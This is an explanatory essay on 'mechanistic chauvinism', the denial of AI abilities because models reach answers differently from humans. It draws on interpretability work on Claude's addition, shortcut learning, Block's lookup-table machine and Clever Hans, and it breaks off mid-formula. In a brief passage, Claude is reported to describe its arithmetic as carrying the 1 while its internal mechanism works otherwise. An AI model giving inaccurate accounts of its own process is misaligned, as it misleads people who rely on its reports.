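# Mechanistic chauvinism: denying AI capabilities because they work differently from human ones

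## The charge, the opposite error and what a capability claim says

Mechanistic chauvinism is the tendency to deny that an artificial intelligence (AI) model has an ability because it reaches its correct answers differently from humans. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf introduced the term in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), the final version of which appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026. The term belongs to a wider dispute about how to infer what a model can do from its test results. People also make the opposite error of crediting a model with an ability only because its answers are right.

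The models discussed here are mostly language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, and it writes by repeating that step. Its developers run a training procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the predictions are good. The model's methods for solving problems, including arithmetic, come from this training rather than from rules someone wrote, and the developers do not know in advance what those methods will be.

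To find a model's mechanism, meaning the internal steps that lead from an input to an answer, researchers have to examine the activity inside the model and interfere with it. This work is called interpretability. In one example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model, Claude, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas and replaced it with the activity for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state on the way to its answer rather than simply retrieving a stock reply.

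The swap matters because researchers can often read information out of a model that plays no part in its answers. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) therefore separate evidence about what a model does, what information its activity holds, and what information it uses. They regard the last kind as the strongest and find it scarce, partly because it requires access to the model's internals. The evidence that does exist is incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a prompt of a few dozen words took people a few hours to analyze.

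### A model that adds in an unfamiliar way

The same Anthropic researchers looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network computes roughly how large the sum is, a second works out its last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. The researchers had considered two more obvious possibilities, a huge memorised table of sums and the longhand method taught in schools, but found neither. When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the digits and carried the 1.

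A person who looks only at this model's answer will say it can add. Another may object that adding means working through the columns and carrying, and that the model did nothing of the kind but has some trick for producing sums.

The objection is the kind of reasoning that Millière and Rathkopf have in mind, but they define chauvinism more narrowly than the word suggests. Their definition covers cases where a model already performs at least as well as the average person. The mistake is to assume that, even then, "any substantive difference in strategy counts as evidence that the model's solution lacks generality". The chauvinist then concludes from the lack of generality that the model lacks real competence. Millière and Rathkopf accept this second step but reject the first, from "different" to "not general". They say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent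 at addition, because the table doesn't help with sums it doesn't contain. But a network that had learned a general procedure for adding could be competent, in their view, however strange the procedure.

So much criticism that mentions mechanism falls outside the charge. The charge doesn't apply to someone who concludes only that Claude does not add the way pupils do, or to someone who shows that a particular odd procedure fails on long numbers. "Mechanism" here means a procedure, not the material that carries it out. Millière and Rathkopf point out that if the definition of an ability includes facts about biological hardware, it logically rules out computers, and there is nothing left to investigate.

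### Why scores and abilities come apart

The argument relies on a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. In Millière and Rathkopf's version, performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a task's standard of success, and competence is the underlying capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. A test score reflects both competence and the other conditions of the test, which can produce a right answer as easily as they can prevent one.

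"Ideal conditions" is the vague part of this definition, because someone has to decide how much help a model may have. A model with a calculator adds very well, but one may doubt that the model is doing the adding. van Duijn and colleagues note that a capacity missing from a bare model can appear once surrounding software gives it tools or memory. Anyone who attributes a capability therefore needs to say whether they mean the bare model or the model together with that software.

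Millière and Rathkopf call the nervous student's anxiety an auxiliary factor, meaning something outside the ability under test that blocks or masks it. Overlooking such factors is the companion error to mechanistic chauvinism. They call this error auxiliary oversight and define it as assuming that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability. Together, the two errors can lead people to deny that a model has an ability whether it fails or succeeds.

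Auxiliary factors in language models are often mundane. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank on grammar. One way to test a model is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence, with 1 or 2 as the answer. Another is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often did better on the second test. The first requires an explicit judgement about grammar as well as sensitivity to it, and some models have trouble with that extra task.

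Too little computation can have a similar effect. One experimental model can run a varying number of rounds of internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds but "glow sticks" after more, with no retraining. A tester who allowed only a few rounds would have recorded a failure of common sense.

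A model's admirers could explain away every failure like this. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions on an extra demand like the one in the grammar test. It must actually worsen performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability in question. Researchers can test the first condition by experiment, but the second is more open to dispute because it depends on what people count as part of the ability.

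### Shortcuts, and what it takes to undo an inference

The AI counterpart of the cheating student is a model that uses a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test was meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the concept in AI research. It describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned to use their location and ignore their appearance.

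At least three rules would have passed the first test: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No number of further pictures of the same sort could have distinguished between them. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut when it succeeds on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. By that definition, a rule that humans wouldn't use is not a shortcut if it keeps working on such data. They admit, though, that which solution counts as the intended one "is clearly in the eye of the beholder", and that people usually expect the rule they would use themselves. It seems to me that chauvinism can enter this otherwise sound concept when a tester calls an unexpected rule a shortcut before trying it on anything new.

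Geirhos and colleagues also retell a story that one of them heard from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s. Laboratory rats appeared to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, although rats see colour poorly. They were actually smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the skill vanished.

Learning about the smell gave the experimenters undercutting evidence. The rats' success was no longer a reason to think they had colour vision, but a rat that smells paint might also see colours. Only the second test, which ruled out smell, gave evidence that the rats lacked the ability. Many arguments about AI conclude that an ability is absent when they have only undercutting evidence. Such evidence can also work in a model's favour. Finding that an awkward answer format caused a failure removes the reason to think the model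 lacks the ability, but doesn't show that the model has it. Millière and Rathkopf therefore treat both successes and failures as defeasible evidence, which later findings can cancel.

### How each error feeds the other

According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models apply this caution almost entirely in one direction. They are quicker to suspect that a good score overstates a model's ability than that a bad score understates it. Millière and Rathkopf suspect, but do not claim to have shown, that this comes from a reasonable wish to restrain anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human qualities into machines. Their explanation is plausible, because someone who has watched people mistake a chatbot's fluency for understanding has a motive to treat every unfamiliar mechanism as a fake.

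Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that current language models are generally intelligent and that some of the resistance to this conclusion is anthropocentric bias. They write that people infer understanding from one another's behaviour, without looking inside one another's heads, and should do the same with machines. Their approach is more careful than trusting a single test because they rank the evidence in tiers, from ordinary conversation up to olympiad medals and beyond, as Johnson explains in an account for their university. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) goes further in principle and argues that reasoning "can, in fact, be purely behavioral", but concedes that the models' reasoning is brittle.

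The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the *Nature* argument in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He wrote that when a human being gives a good answer, the fact that a human brain produced it is part of the evidence, and taking account of it is not bias. Millière and Rathkopf unexpectedly support him on this narrow point. They observe that psychological tests of people rely on background assumptions about how people typically work, and that nobody can take those assumptions for granted with a language model. Behaviour is still evidence about a model, but inferences from it lack the support those assumptions provide in the human case, and calling the request for a replacement "anthropocentric" does not provide one.

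### Three claims about addition

People disagree about whether Claude can add partly because they use "can" to make several different claims. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, on which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The definition doesn't specify how wide a range of cases "reliably" covers, and it doesn't mention method.

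The most modest capability claim is a task claim, that the system succeeds reliably on a stated range of tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. As the title indicates, the models don't use the method taught in school. But the test covered every pair in the range, so no discovery about mechanism could change those scores for the wording used, and a memorised table with the same score would support the same task claim.

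Mechanism becomes relevant when a claim of generality extends to untested cases. A lookup table covers only its entries. Claude's two paths could keep working for larger numbers, as long as the rough path's estimate is off by less than five. Suppose that path puts 36 + 59 at about 92, and the other path gives a last digit of 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. If the estimates get worse as the numbers grow, the method will start to give answers that are off by ten. A tester can use the details of the procedure to decide where to look for such errors, but knowing only that pupils add differently doesn't help.

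In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a weakness of this type in another model, Qwen3-4B, when it added three ten-digit numbers. The model represents the carry as a noisy continuous quantity, and the digit tends to come out one too high or too low when that quantity is close to the point where the carry should change. This finding weakens a claim that the model can add numbers in general, because noise near that threshold causes errors. It also makes it possible to predict which sums are at risk.

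A process claim asserts that a system succeeds in the same way humans do, which makes it the strongest of the three in one respect. A difference in mechanism is direct evidence against such a claim, so citing one is not chauvinism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a system has a human competence because its outputs match human ones. Its target is Centaur, a language model that imitates people's choices in psychology experiments. The paper argues that a model's good fit to human behaviour does not show that it uses the same mechanism as humans. Claude's remark about carrying the 1 is no better as evidence of how it adds. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately.

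A process claim also depends on facts about people. Anthropic compared Claude's method with longhand addition, which schools teach for use on paper, but when adding 36 and 59 in their heads, some people may well estimate first and then fix the last digit.

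## Philosophical arguments about equal behaviour and different mechanisms

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing recognised the problem of chauvinism in an objection he raised to his own proposal. A man pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, so it seems unfair to make a machine pretend to be a man. The machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what people do.

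Turing called the objection very strong but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. He took a pass as enough to credit the machine and a failure as inconclusive. His test therefore helps a machine with unusual methods only if it can hide them. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Whether or not Turing intended the mistake, a machine playing his game has a reason to make similar ones.

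His answer also does not address the opposite worry, that a machine might pass using a method that deserves no credit. The philosopher Ned Block discussed it in two papers, and tried to do so without penalising a system for being unlike people.

### Too strict or too generous

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block called a theory of mind chauvinist if it denies mental properties to systems that have them, and liberal if it grants them to systems that don't. The theory that pain is a particular brain state is chauvinist because it denies pain to any creature that has a mind but no brain. Block's main target was functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever the creature is made of.

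Block thought functionalism attributed minds to things that lack them. In a toy version of the theory, pain is the state that skin damage causes, and that itself causes a cry of "ouch" and a state of worry, which wrinkles the brow. A simple device with artificial skin, a brow, a recording of "ouch" and two internal states wired up in the right order would satisfy this definition but feel nothing. Against more serious versions, Block imagined a human-looking body with a crowd of little men in its head. Each man follows one rule, such as pressing a certain button and changing the card on the wall from G to M when a certain light comes on. Together they carry out a complete table of some person's internal states and responses, so the body behaves just as that person would. A theorist can exclude the little men by tying the definition of mental states more closely to human psychology, but the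 definition then also excludes creatures whose minds work differently from ours. Block argued that no version of functionalism avoids both faults.

The example depends on the reader sharing Block's intuition that a head full of little men has no mind. The philosopher William Lycan replied that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a real brain would also see only busy activity, and might find it just as absurd that this was anyone's experience. Block granted in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that intuitions about such creatures are too easy to manipulate to be relied on alone.

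The dilemma also applies to abilities such as addition, though less strongly. Requiring the school method would exclude a machine that adds well in some other way, while judging only by a list of right answers would count a memorised table as able to add. Testers can avoid both errors by checking whether the system gets new sums right, but they have no such option for pain.

### A machine with every reply in store

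Block's 1981 paper defends psychologism, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He opened with a case in which the processing should not matter. People meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Psychologists on both sides then discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones, as if a designer had chosen different engineering options throughout. Block wrote that denying the Martians intelligence for this reason would be "crude human chauvinism".

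Block then described a machine whose processing, he thought, should matter. The test lasts an hour, and a typist can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's contributions make sense throughout. To make the replies convincing, the team might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the conversations the team kept. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge then types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

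A variant avoids much duplication by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply for each thing the judge might say at each point. Either version has a sensible answer to anything the judge can type. Yet Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because one of its programmers had to think of any good pun it makes.

He supported this with a chess story that a colleague told him was true. A man plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and relays each one's moves to the other. He seems brilliant until someone notices the method.

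Block considered the objection that his argument is chauvinist about machines. He replied that it doesn't rest on the mere fact that the machine processes information differently from humans. In his view, the machine lacks intelligence because it only searches through stored strings, and he would say the same of an identical machine that came into being by cosmic accident, without programmers. His version of psychologism rules out at least one way of producing behaviour but doesn't require all intelligent systems to work the same way. A weakness of the argument is that Block could not say what the missing "richness" of processing consists in. He suggested that it might involve applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but admitted that he wished he could say more.

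### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

The obvious objection is that no such machine could exist. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, the tree would need 1,000 replies for the first exchange, a million for the second and 10<sup>30</sup> for the tenth. A team writing a billion replies a second would need about 32 trillion years. Real conversation is far less restricted. Block's rough figure for an hour-long conversation was 10<sup>1500</sup> strings. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimated that the tree would have well over 10<sup>17,000</sup> nodes, even with the judge limited mostly to common words.

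Block answered that he needed only a logical possibility. He was attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition like that. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted this, but pointed out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that storage in the real world is limited. If a machine converses sensibly for long enough, the judge can infer that it isn't using a complete table, because a table that size couldn't be stored.

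In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculated how long a Turing test must last to rule out a machine that only looks up stored conversations. He assumed speech at 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, or about 16.7 bits a second. At that rate, the number of conversations to store doubles roughly every 0.06 seconds. A store as large as the universe, holding one bit in every smallest physically meaningful volume, would have room for about 2<sup>610</sup> bits, enough for a test of about 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add less than one second. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, and a store a mile in radius with a more realistic density would be enough for less than six seconds.

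So behaviour, combined with some physics, can be evidence about mechanism. This inference rules out a complete table but not a smaller one with some tricks added. Block himself suggested such a hybrid, with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting key words and returning stock replies. McDermott answers that nobody has shown that such tricks come close to making the table small enough. A program can save space by storing the judge's name in a single slot instead of having a separate branch for every name, but that barely reduces a number like 10<sup>17,000</sup>. He thinks programmers who kept adding devices until the program really could converse would be doing AI research.

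A lookup table for the 10,000 two-number sums on which Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their models would fit in a small file, so physical limits on storage don't rule one out. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) calls it misleading to picture language models in general as giant lookup tables, since most of what they produce recombines patterns from many sources. But models do sometimes reproduce training text word for word, and Lin treats copying as something to check for in each case.

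Shieber also calculated how quickly a test can establish a general capacity, which he defined, for illustration, as getting at least half of all possible questions right. A system without that capacity has a chance below e<sup>−*k*/16</sup> of getting more than three quarters of *k* randomly chosen questions right. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. But the result applies only to the range of questions from which the tester draws, as with the pictures of stars and moons.

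Some philosophers also dispute what Block says about the machine itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to his paper, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott doubts that the machine must lack intelligence. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing calculations with stored results. If cognitive scientists one day wrote a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle turn it into a table with the same replies. McDermott thinks that anyone who credited the original with mental states should credit the table as well. He adds that the table would have a shorter lifespan. It would run out of replies after the hour, whereas the original program could carry on, and this is the important difference for a claim about capability.

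Even if nobody can build the machine, Block's case shows that two systems can give equally good answers across a fixed range when only one has a method that extends beyond it. Those answers therefore cannot settle whether either system's ability is general.

### The case against the chauvinist, in steps

Millière and Rathkopf also deny competence to a lookup table. Their argument against the chauvinist can be set out like this:

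1. A system is competent at a task if it has a procedure that works across the task's whole range, including on cases it has not met.
2. More than one procedure can work across that range.
3. So a procedure can differ from the one people use and still work across the range.
4. So the bare fact that a model's procedure differs from the human one does not show that the model lacks competence.

It is hard to deny that addition has several general procedures, but easier to dispute the definition of competence. The definition suits addition because a sum has a right answer whatever the method, but some abilities are defined partly by their method. A pianist who plays a piece from memory isn't sight-reading, even if she plays every note on the page. A critic who thinks that reasoning or understanding resembles sight-reading can reject the definition without being biased against machines, but needs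 to explain which features of the human procedure are essential and why. Without that explanation, the critic could keep adding whatever the latest model lacks to the list of essential features.

Defining reasoning by the human procedure also shifts the question, to some extent, from what a model can do to how it does it. "This model does not reason as people do" is a claim about process, and it can be true of a model that solves every problem it is given.

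### The only yardstick available

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition may be the proper standard for judging language models because there is no other. Humans are the only undisputed example of a system whose thinking works through language, and the models acquire their capacities from text that humans wrote.

Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start there, but they borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of an "investigative kind", a category that guides a search without fixing what the search must find. Anthropic's researchers treated the school method of addition this way. A chauvinist who failed to find that method in the model would have stopped looking and reported that the model could not add. Millière and Rathkopf expect that repeatedly revising categories like this may eventually produce new ones that better explain what machines do well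 and badly.

Their other reply is the point about hardware: a definition that mentions it excludes computers before anyone runs an experiment.

This reply works against someone who insists on neurons, but not against a critic who defines the capability as running the human algorithm. A computer could in principle run that algorithm, so whether it does is an empirical question. Only the appeal to investigative kinds has any force against this critic, and it is more advice about research than a proof. Neither reply does much to address the other half of the objection, that the models learned from human text, which affects how strongly a good score counts as evidence of a capability.

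### When a difference is evidence

The four-step argument shows that a difference in method doesn't prove a lack of competence. The difference could still be weak evidence of incompetence, and a person could say so without chauvinism. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, helps to show when a difference in method counts as such evidence.

Suppose a tester starts with a probability of 0.5 that a model's ability is general, and a general ability would produce a high score with probability 0.9. Write *q* for the chance that a model without the general ability gets the same score. After a high score, the probability that the ability is general is

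(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *q*).

If *q* is 0.05, this comes to 0.45 / 0.475, or about 0.95. If *q* is 0.5, it comes to 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. If *q* is 0.9, it comes to 0.5, which is where the tester started, so the tester has learned nothing from the score. The figures are invented, but the probability would fall as *q* rises with other figures too.

In this calculation, a difference in mechanism matters only if it changes *q* by providing other ways to get the score. A tester may set *q* at 0.05 for a human candidate, who could hardly have memorised the whole question bank. The tester should raise *q* after learning that the candidate is a model whose training text may have included the questions. This makes more precise Tim Maudlin's remark that the human brain behind an answer is part of the evidence. But if the tester learns only that the model estimates the size of a sum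 before determining the last digit, *q* and the result should stay the same, unless this suggests some way to score well without being able to add in general.

The tester can also regain confidence. Suppose the tester's probability that the ability is general has fallen to 0.64 because the model may have memorised the answers, and researchers then examine the model and find a general procedure that people don't use. The researchers could be wrong, but if they are ten times as likely to report such a procedure when the ability is general as when it isn't, the probability returns to 0.95. The model still works differently from people, but the tester now has a reason to think that the procedure produced the score and will keep working.

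A critic might start from a lower probability because unfamiliar methods have often turned out to be brittle. That is legitimate if the track record supports it, but the effect is small when the test is hard to pass by other means. With *q* at 0.05, starting from 0.4 instead of 0.5 still leaves the tester at 0.92. A track record is also only a substitute for knowledge of the particular method. Once researchers know in detail what the procedure does and where it fails, the fact that people use a different one adds nothing to a judgement about generality. Chauvinism, in these terms, means always counting the difference against the model, whatever else the tester knows.

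### Two ways to explain an ability away

The same questions arise in a larger dispute over whether language models have minds at all. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the term deflationists for people who reject every attribution of a mind to these models, and examines two of their strategies. The paper starts from the position that we should provisionally credit a speaker with a mind if its conversation is coherent and knowledgeable. It argues that without a special reason to distrust appearances, "only chauvinism should lead us to an initial denial of mindedness".

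One strategy for denying that a model has some capacity is to point to failures of robustness. If the model had the capacity, it should succeed on every type of task for which that capacity is enough. When it fails on some of them, the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes. This argument isn't chauvinistic, because it relies on wrong answers rather than strange methods. Grzankowski and colleagues accept it in principle but think people apply it too quickly. For example, language models were known for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", but a model typically receives the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake has more to do with its lack of direct access to the letters than with poor reasoning.

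People also make odd errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with how some models answer an old riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some models gave it even when the riddle had been changed to say that the mother had died in a crash. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer too quickly. The comparison shows that someone who can reason may still make one such error, but it is little help in judging a model that makes them all the time. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a capacity.

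They raise two harder problems for the strategy. First, a tester needs new questions to rule out memorisation, but it is unclear how new they must be. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle is probably not enough, though human test-takers also rely heavily on having seen similar problems. Second, the tester has to decide which features of the human capacity are essential to it. People usually feel discomfort, for example, when evidence contradicts their beliefs. On a strict theory of belief, a system without that discomfort has no beliefs, and on a very loose one a chess computer has them. This is a practical form of Block's dilemma, because the tester's theory determines which departures from the human pattern count as failures.

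The other strategy appeals to causal history, meaning how a model was trained or how it computes its output. In one version, talk of a mental capacity is superfluous because the model is only multiplying matrices or only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this follows only if the two explanations compete and the mechanistic one is better. Human behaviour can be explained in terms of neurons, and most people don't think that this rules out explaining it in terms of beliefs. Training on prediction doesn't exclude reasoning either, because completing "2 + 2 =" is both a prediction task and an arithmetic task. The matrix explanation also fits every possible output equally well, so it can't be used to predict which tasks a model will fail. Lin similarly accepts "next-token predictor" as a description of the mechanism but rejects it as a complete account of what these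 systems can do.

In the other version, the system's history is supposed to rule out the capacity. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text cannot rest on any model of the reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a system might learn to represent what people think while predicting what they write, or during later training on human ratings. Showing that a system has not learned this requires evidence about the system. Other arguments of this type assume that a mind needs a body, which cognitive scientists still disagree about.

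### What a deflationist can still say

These replies are effective against slogans but weaker against a deflationist who names a particular shortcut and predicts where it will fail. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves observe that brittle performance is predicted by the hypothesis of superficial pattern matching, not by next-word training alone. A deflationist can adopt that hypothesis and test it.

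The best deflationary answer also questions the starting point. When a stranger writes coherent letters for years, the letters are good evidence of a mind because few other things could have produced them. A language model has learned from an immense record of human writing, which makes humanlike text more likely whether or not the capacity behind it is present. In the earlier example, this means a higher *q*. The deflationist only needs to show that the conversation is weaker evidence than it would be from a person, not that the capacity is absent. This argument isn't chauvinist, because it would apply equally to a human who had studied the same record in order to imitate it.

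Grzankowski and colleagues concede that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly fully explains why models produce such descriptions, so we need not suppose that the models feel anything. They defend only a "modest inflationism", under which we can attribute belief and knowledge to models in a thin sense but should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

The concession applies to some abilities more than others. A model can draw on many human accounts of being in pain, and nobody has a way to check whether its own account is true. But a model that reliably adds randomly chosen pairs of numbers with up to ten digits cannot have copied the answers, because there are 10<sup>20</sup> such ordered pairs, far more than any collection of text contains.

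## What psychology and test theory say about how an answer is produced

Choosing sums at random rules out copied answers, but there are other ways to be right without calculating, as a German horse called Clever Hans showed. In the early 1900s he appeared to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composers of pieces of music, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission tested him at length in 1904. According to FutureLearn, a provider of online courses, the commission included two zoologists, a psychologist, a horse trainer and a circus manager, and found no trickery. Hans could perform even when his trainer was away.

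The commission handed the case to Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist, who varied the conditions. Hans did worse when the questioner stood farther away. When he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer, he was hardly ever right. By 1907 Pfungst had worked out that Hans was watching people's faces. Hans stopped tapping when the questioner's expression changed slightly at the right number. Mitchell (2026), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, adds that Pfungst's own face gave the answers away even when he tried to prevent it.

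Of the two main controls, using a questioner who didn't know the answer was more convincing than keeping the questioner out of Hans's sight. Hans hated losing sight of the questioner. An observer quoted by the podcast Skeptoid wrote that the horse backed up to get a view, and broke his rope when someone tied him to stop this. A defender of Hans could therefore blame those failures on distress, an auxiliary factor. That defence doesn't work for the other control, because a questioner who doesn't know the answer can stand in the usual place and ask in the usual way, and a horse that could add wouldn't need the questioner to know the answer. This control both undercut the case for Hans's arithmetic and gave direct evidence that he couldn't do any.

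The experiments also showed that Hans could read tiny, involuntary changes in human faces, an ability nobody had set out to test. Pfungst then took the horse's place, tapping with his hand until he saw a person's expression change. He could read 23 of the 25 people he tried, and Hans had also failed to read one of the other two.

Pfungst was not doing arithmetic when he got a number this way, although he was human and knew how to add. The method works only if somebody else has done the sum, so it isn't arithmetic whether a man or a horse uses it. The conclusion that Hans was not doing arithmetic therefore did not depend on his being a horse. It was also consistent with the task claim that Hans reliably gave the right answer when he could see someone who knew it.

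### Rules for interpreting animals

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had published a rule against this kind of mistake in 1894. Under Morgan's Canon, researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. Many readers have taken it as a ban on mental explanations wherever a behaviourist one is possible. Curry argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that this is a misreading, and that Morgan meant only to stop researchers from accepting default interpretations of what animals do. Under the Canon, Pfungst would have considered face-reading before arithmetic, but he still needed experiments to find out which was true.

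It is harder to apply to a language model, because people may disagree about which explanation is the lower one. For example, a table of 10,000 memorised sums needs no calculation but a lot of storage, while a general procedure for adding can be very short.

The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite error, a refusal to see humanlike traits in animals that have them, "anthropodenial". Part of his case was that when two closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to suppose that they inherited one mental process than that each evolved its own. This argument works for chimpanzees but not for language models, which share no ancestor with us. Language models have learned from human text, but as the last section explained, that also gives them other ways to produce humanlike answers.

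In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner described another bias, "anthropofabulation", which combines a human-centred definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated idea of how well people perform. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea to neural networks. It argues that critics have examined the machines' scores sceptically but paid very little attention to how they themselves chose and scored the human equivalent. Someone who says that a model can't add because it gets one ten-digit sum in a thousand wrong is anthropofabulating if most people would do worse. Buckner's remedy was David Hume's principle that when people and animals share a mental operation, we must explain it the same way in both.

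Millière and Rathkopf say that mechanistic chauvinism resembles the bias Buckner describes but concerns process, whereas Buckner's concerns the meaning of psychological terms and the level of performance. Measuring how well real people perform corrects an inflated idea of human performance, but it doesn't help with a mechanistic chauvinist, who may already have an accurate idea of how well people do and accept that the model does better.

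### When test designers ask about process

Human test-takers also face questions about how they got their answers. In the United States, the rules are in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), written jointly by associations for educational research (AERA) and psychology (APA) and a council on educational measurement (NCME). The book uses "construct" to mean the characteristic a test is designed to measure, such as mathematics achievement or anxiety. According to the book, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores for a particular use, and it is incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test". Mathematics scores might be good evidence for placing pupils in their next course but poor evidence for judging their teachers.

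Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. It can suffer because the test covers too little or because it also measures something else. An anxiety test that records only physical reactions misses the emotional side. A mathematics test with wordy questions also measures reading, so pupils who are still learning English may score below their mathematical ability. The reading demand here is the same thing as an auxiliary factor. Irrelevant influences can also raise a score, as when a pupil already knows the subject of a reading passage.

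Examiners can detect such problems by collecting evidence on "response processes", meaning what people do to arrive at their answers. They can ask test-takers about their strategies, keep successive drafts of an essay, time the responses or track eye movements. They can also check whether markers are grading the content or being swayed by neat handwriting. Asking a language model about its strategy is especially risky, as Claude's remark about carrying the 1 showed.

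The *Standards* give the example of a test of mathematical reasoning. Instead of reasoning about the material, some test-takers may follow a standard algorithm that works only for the specific items on the test. Suppose every question asks for 10% of a price, and a pupil has learned to move the decimal point one place to the left. She gets full marks but can't work out a 15% discount in a shop. Her method is entirely human, and a teacher may have taught it to her, but it covers so few cases that her score is not good evidence that she understands percentages.

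The *Standards* call for evidence about process only when the interpretation of the scores depends on premises about what test-takers do mentally. If the construct concerns only whether someone solved the problem, several routes to the solution may be acceptable. A process claim always depends on such premises, while a task claim doesn't. A claim of generality depends on them whenever the tester expects success on new cases because of the method that produced the earlier successes.

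### Human tests given to machines

The *Standards* also make anyone who interprets scores in a way that nobody has validated responsible for justifying the new interpretation. Giving a human test to a language model is an extreme case. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2026, first released in 2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that reading the results as measurements of human traits is an "ontological error". They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of 0 would not mean that it had died.

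Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. In a simple model, a person's answer to one question is

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*,

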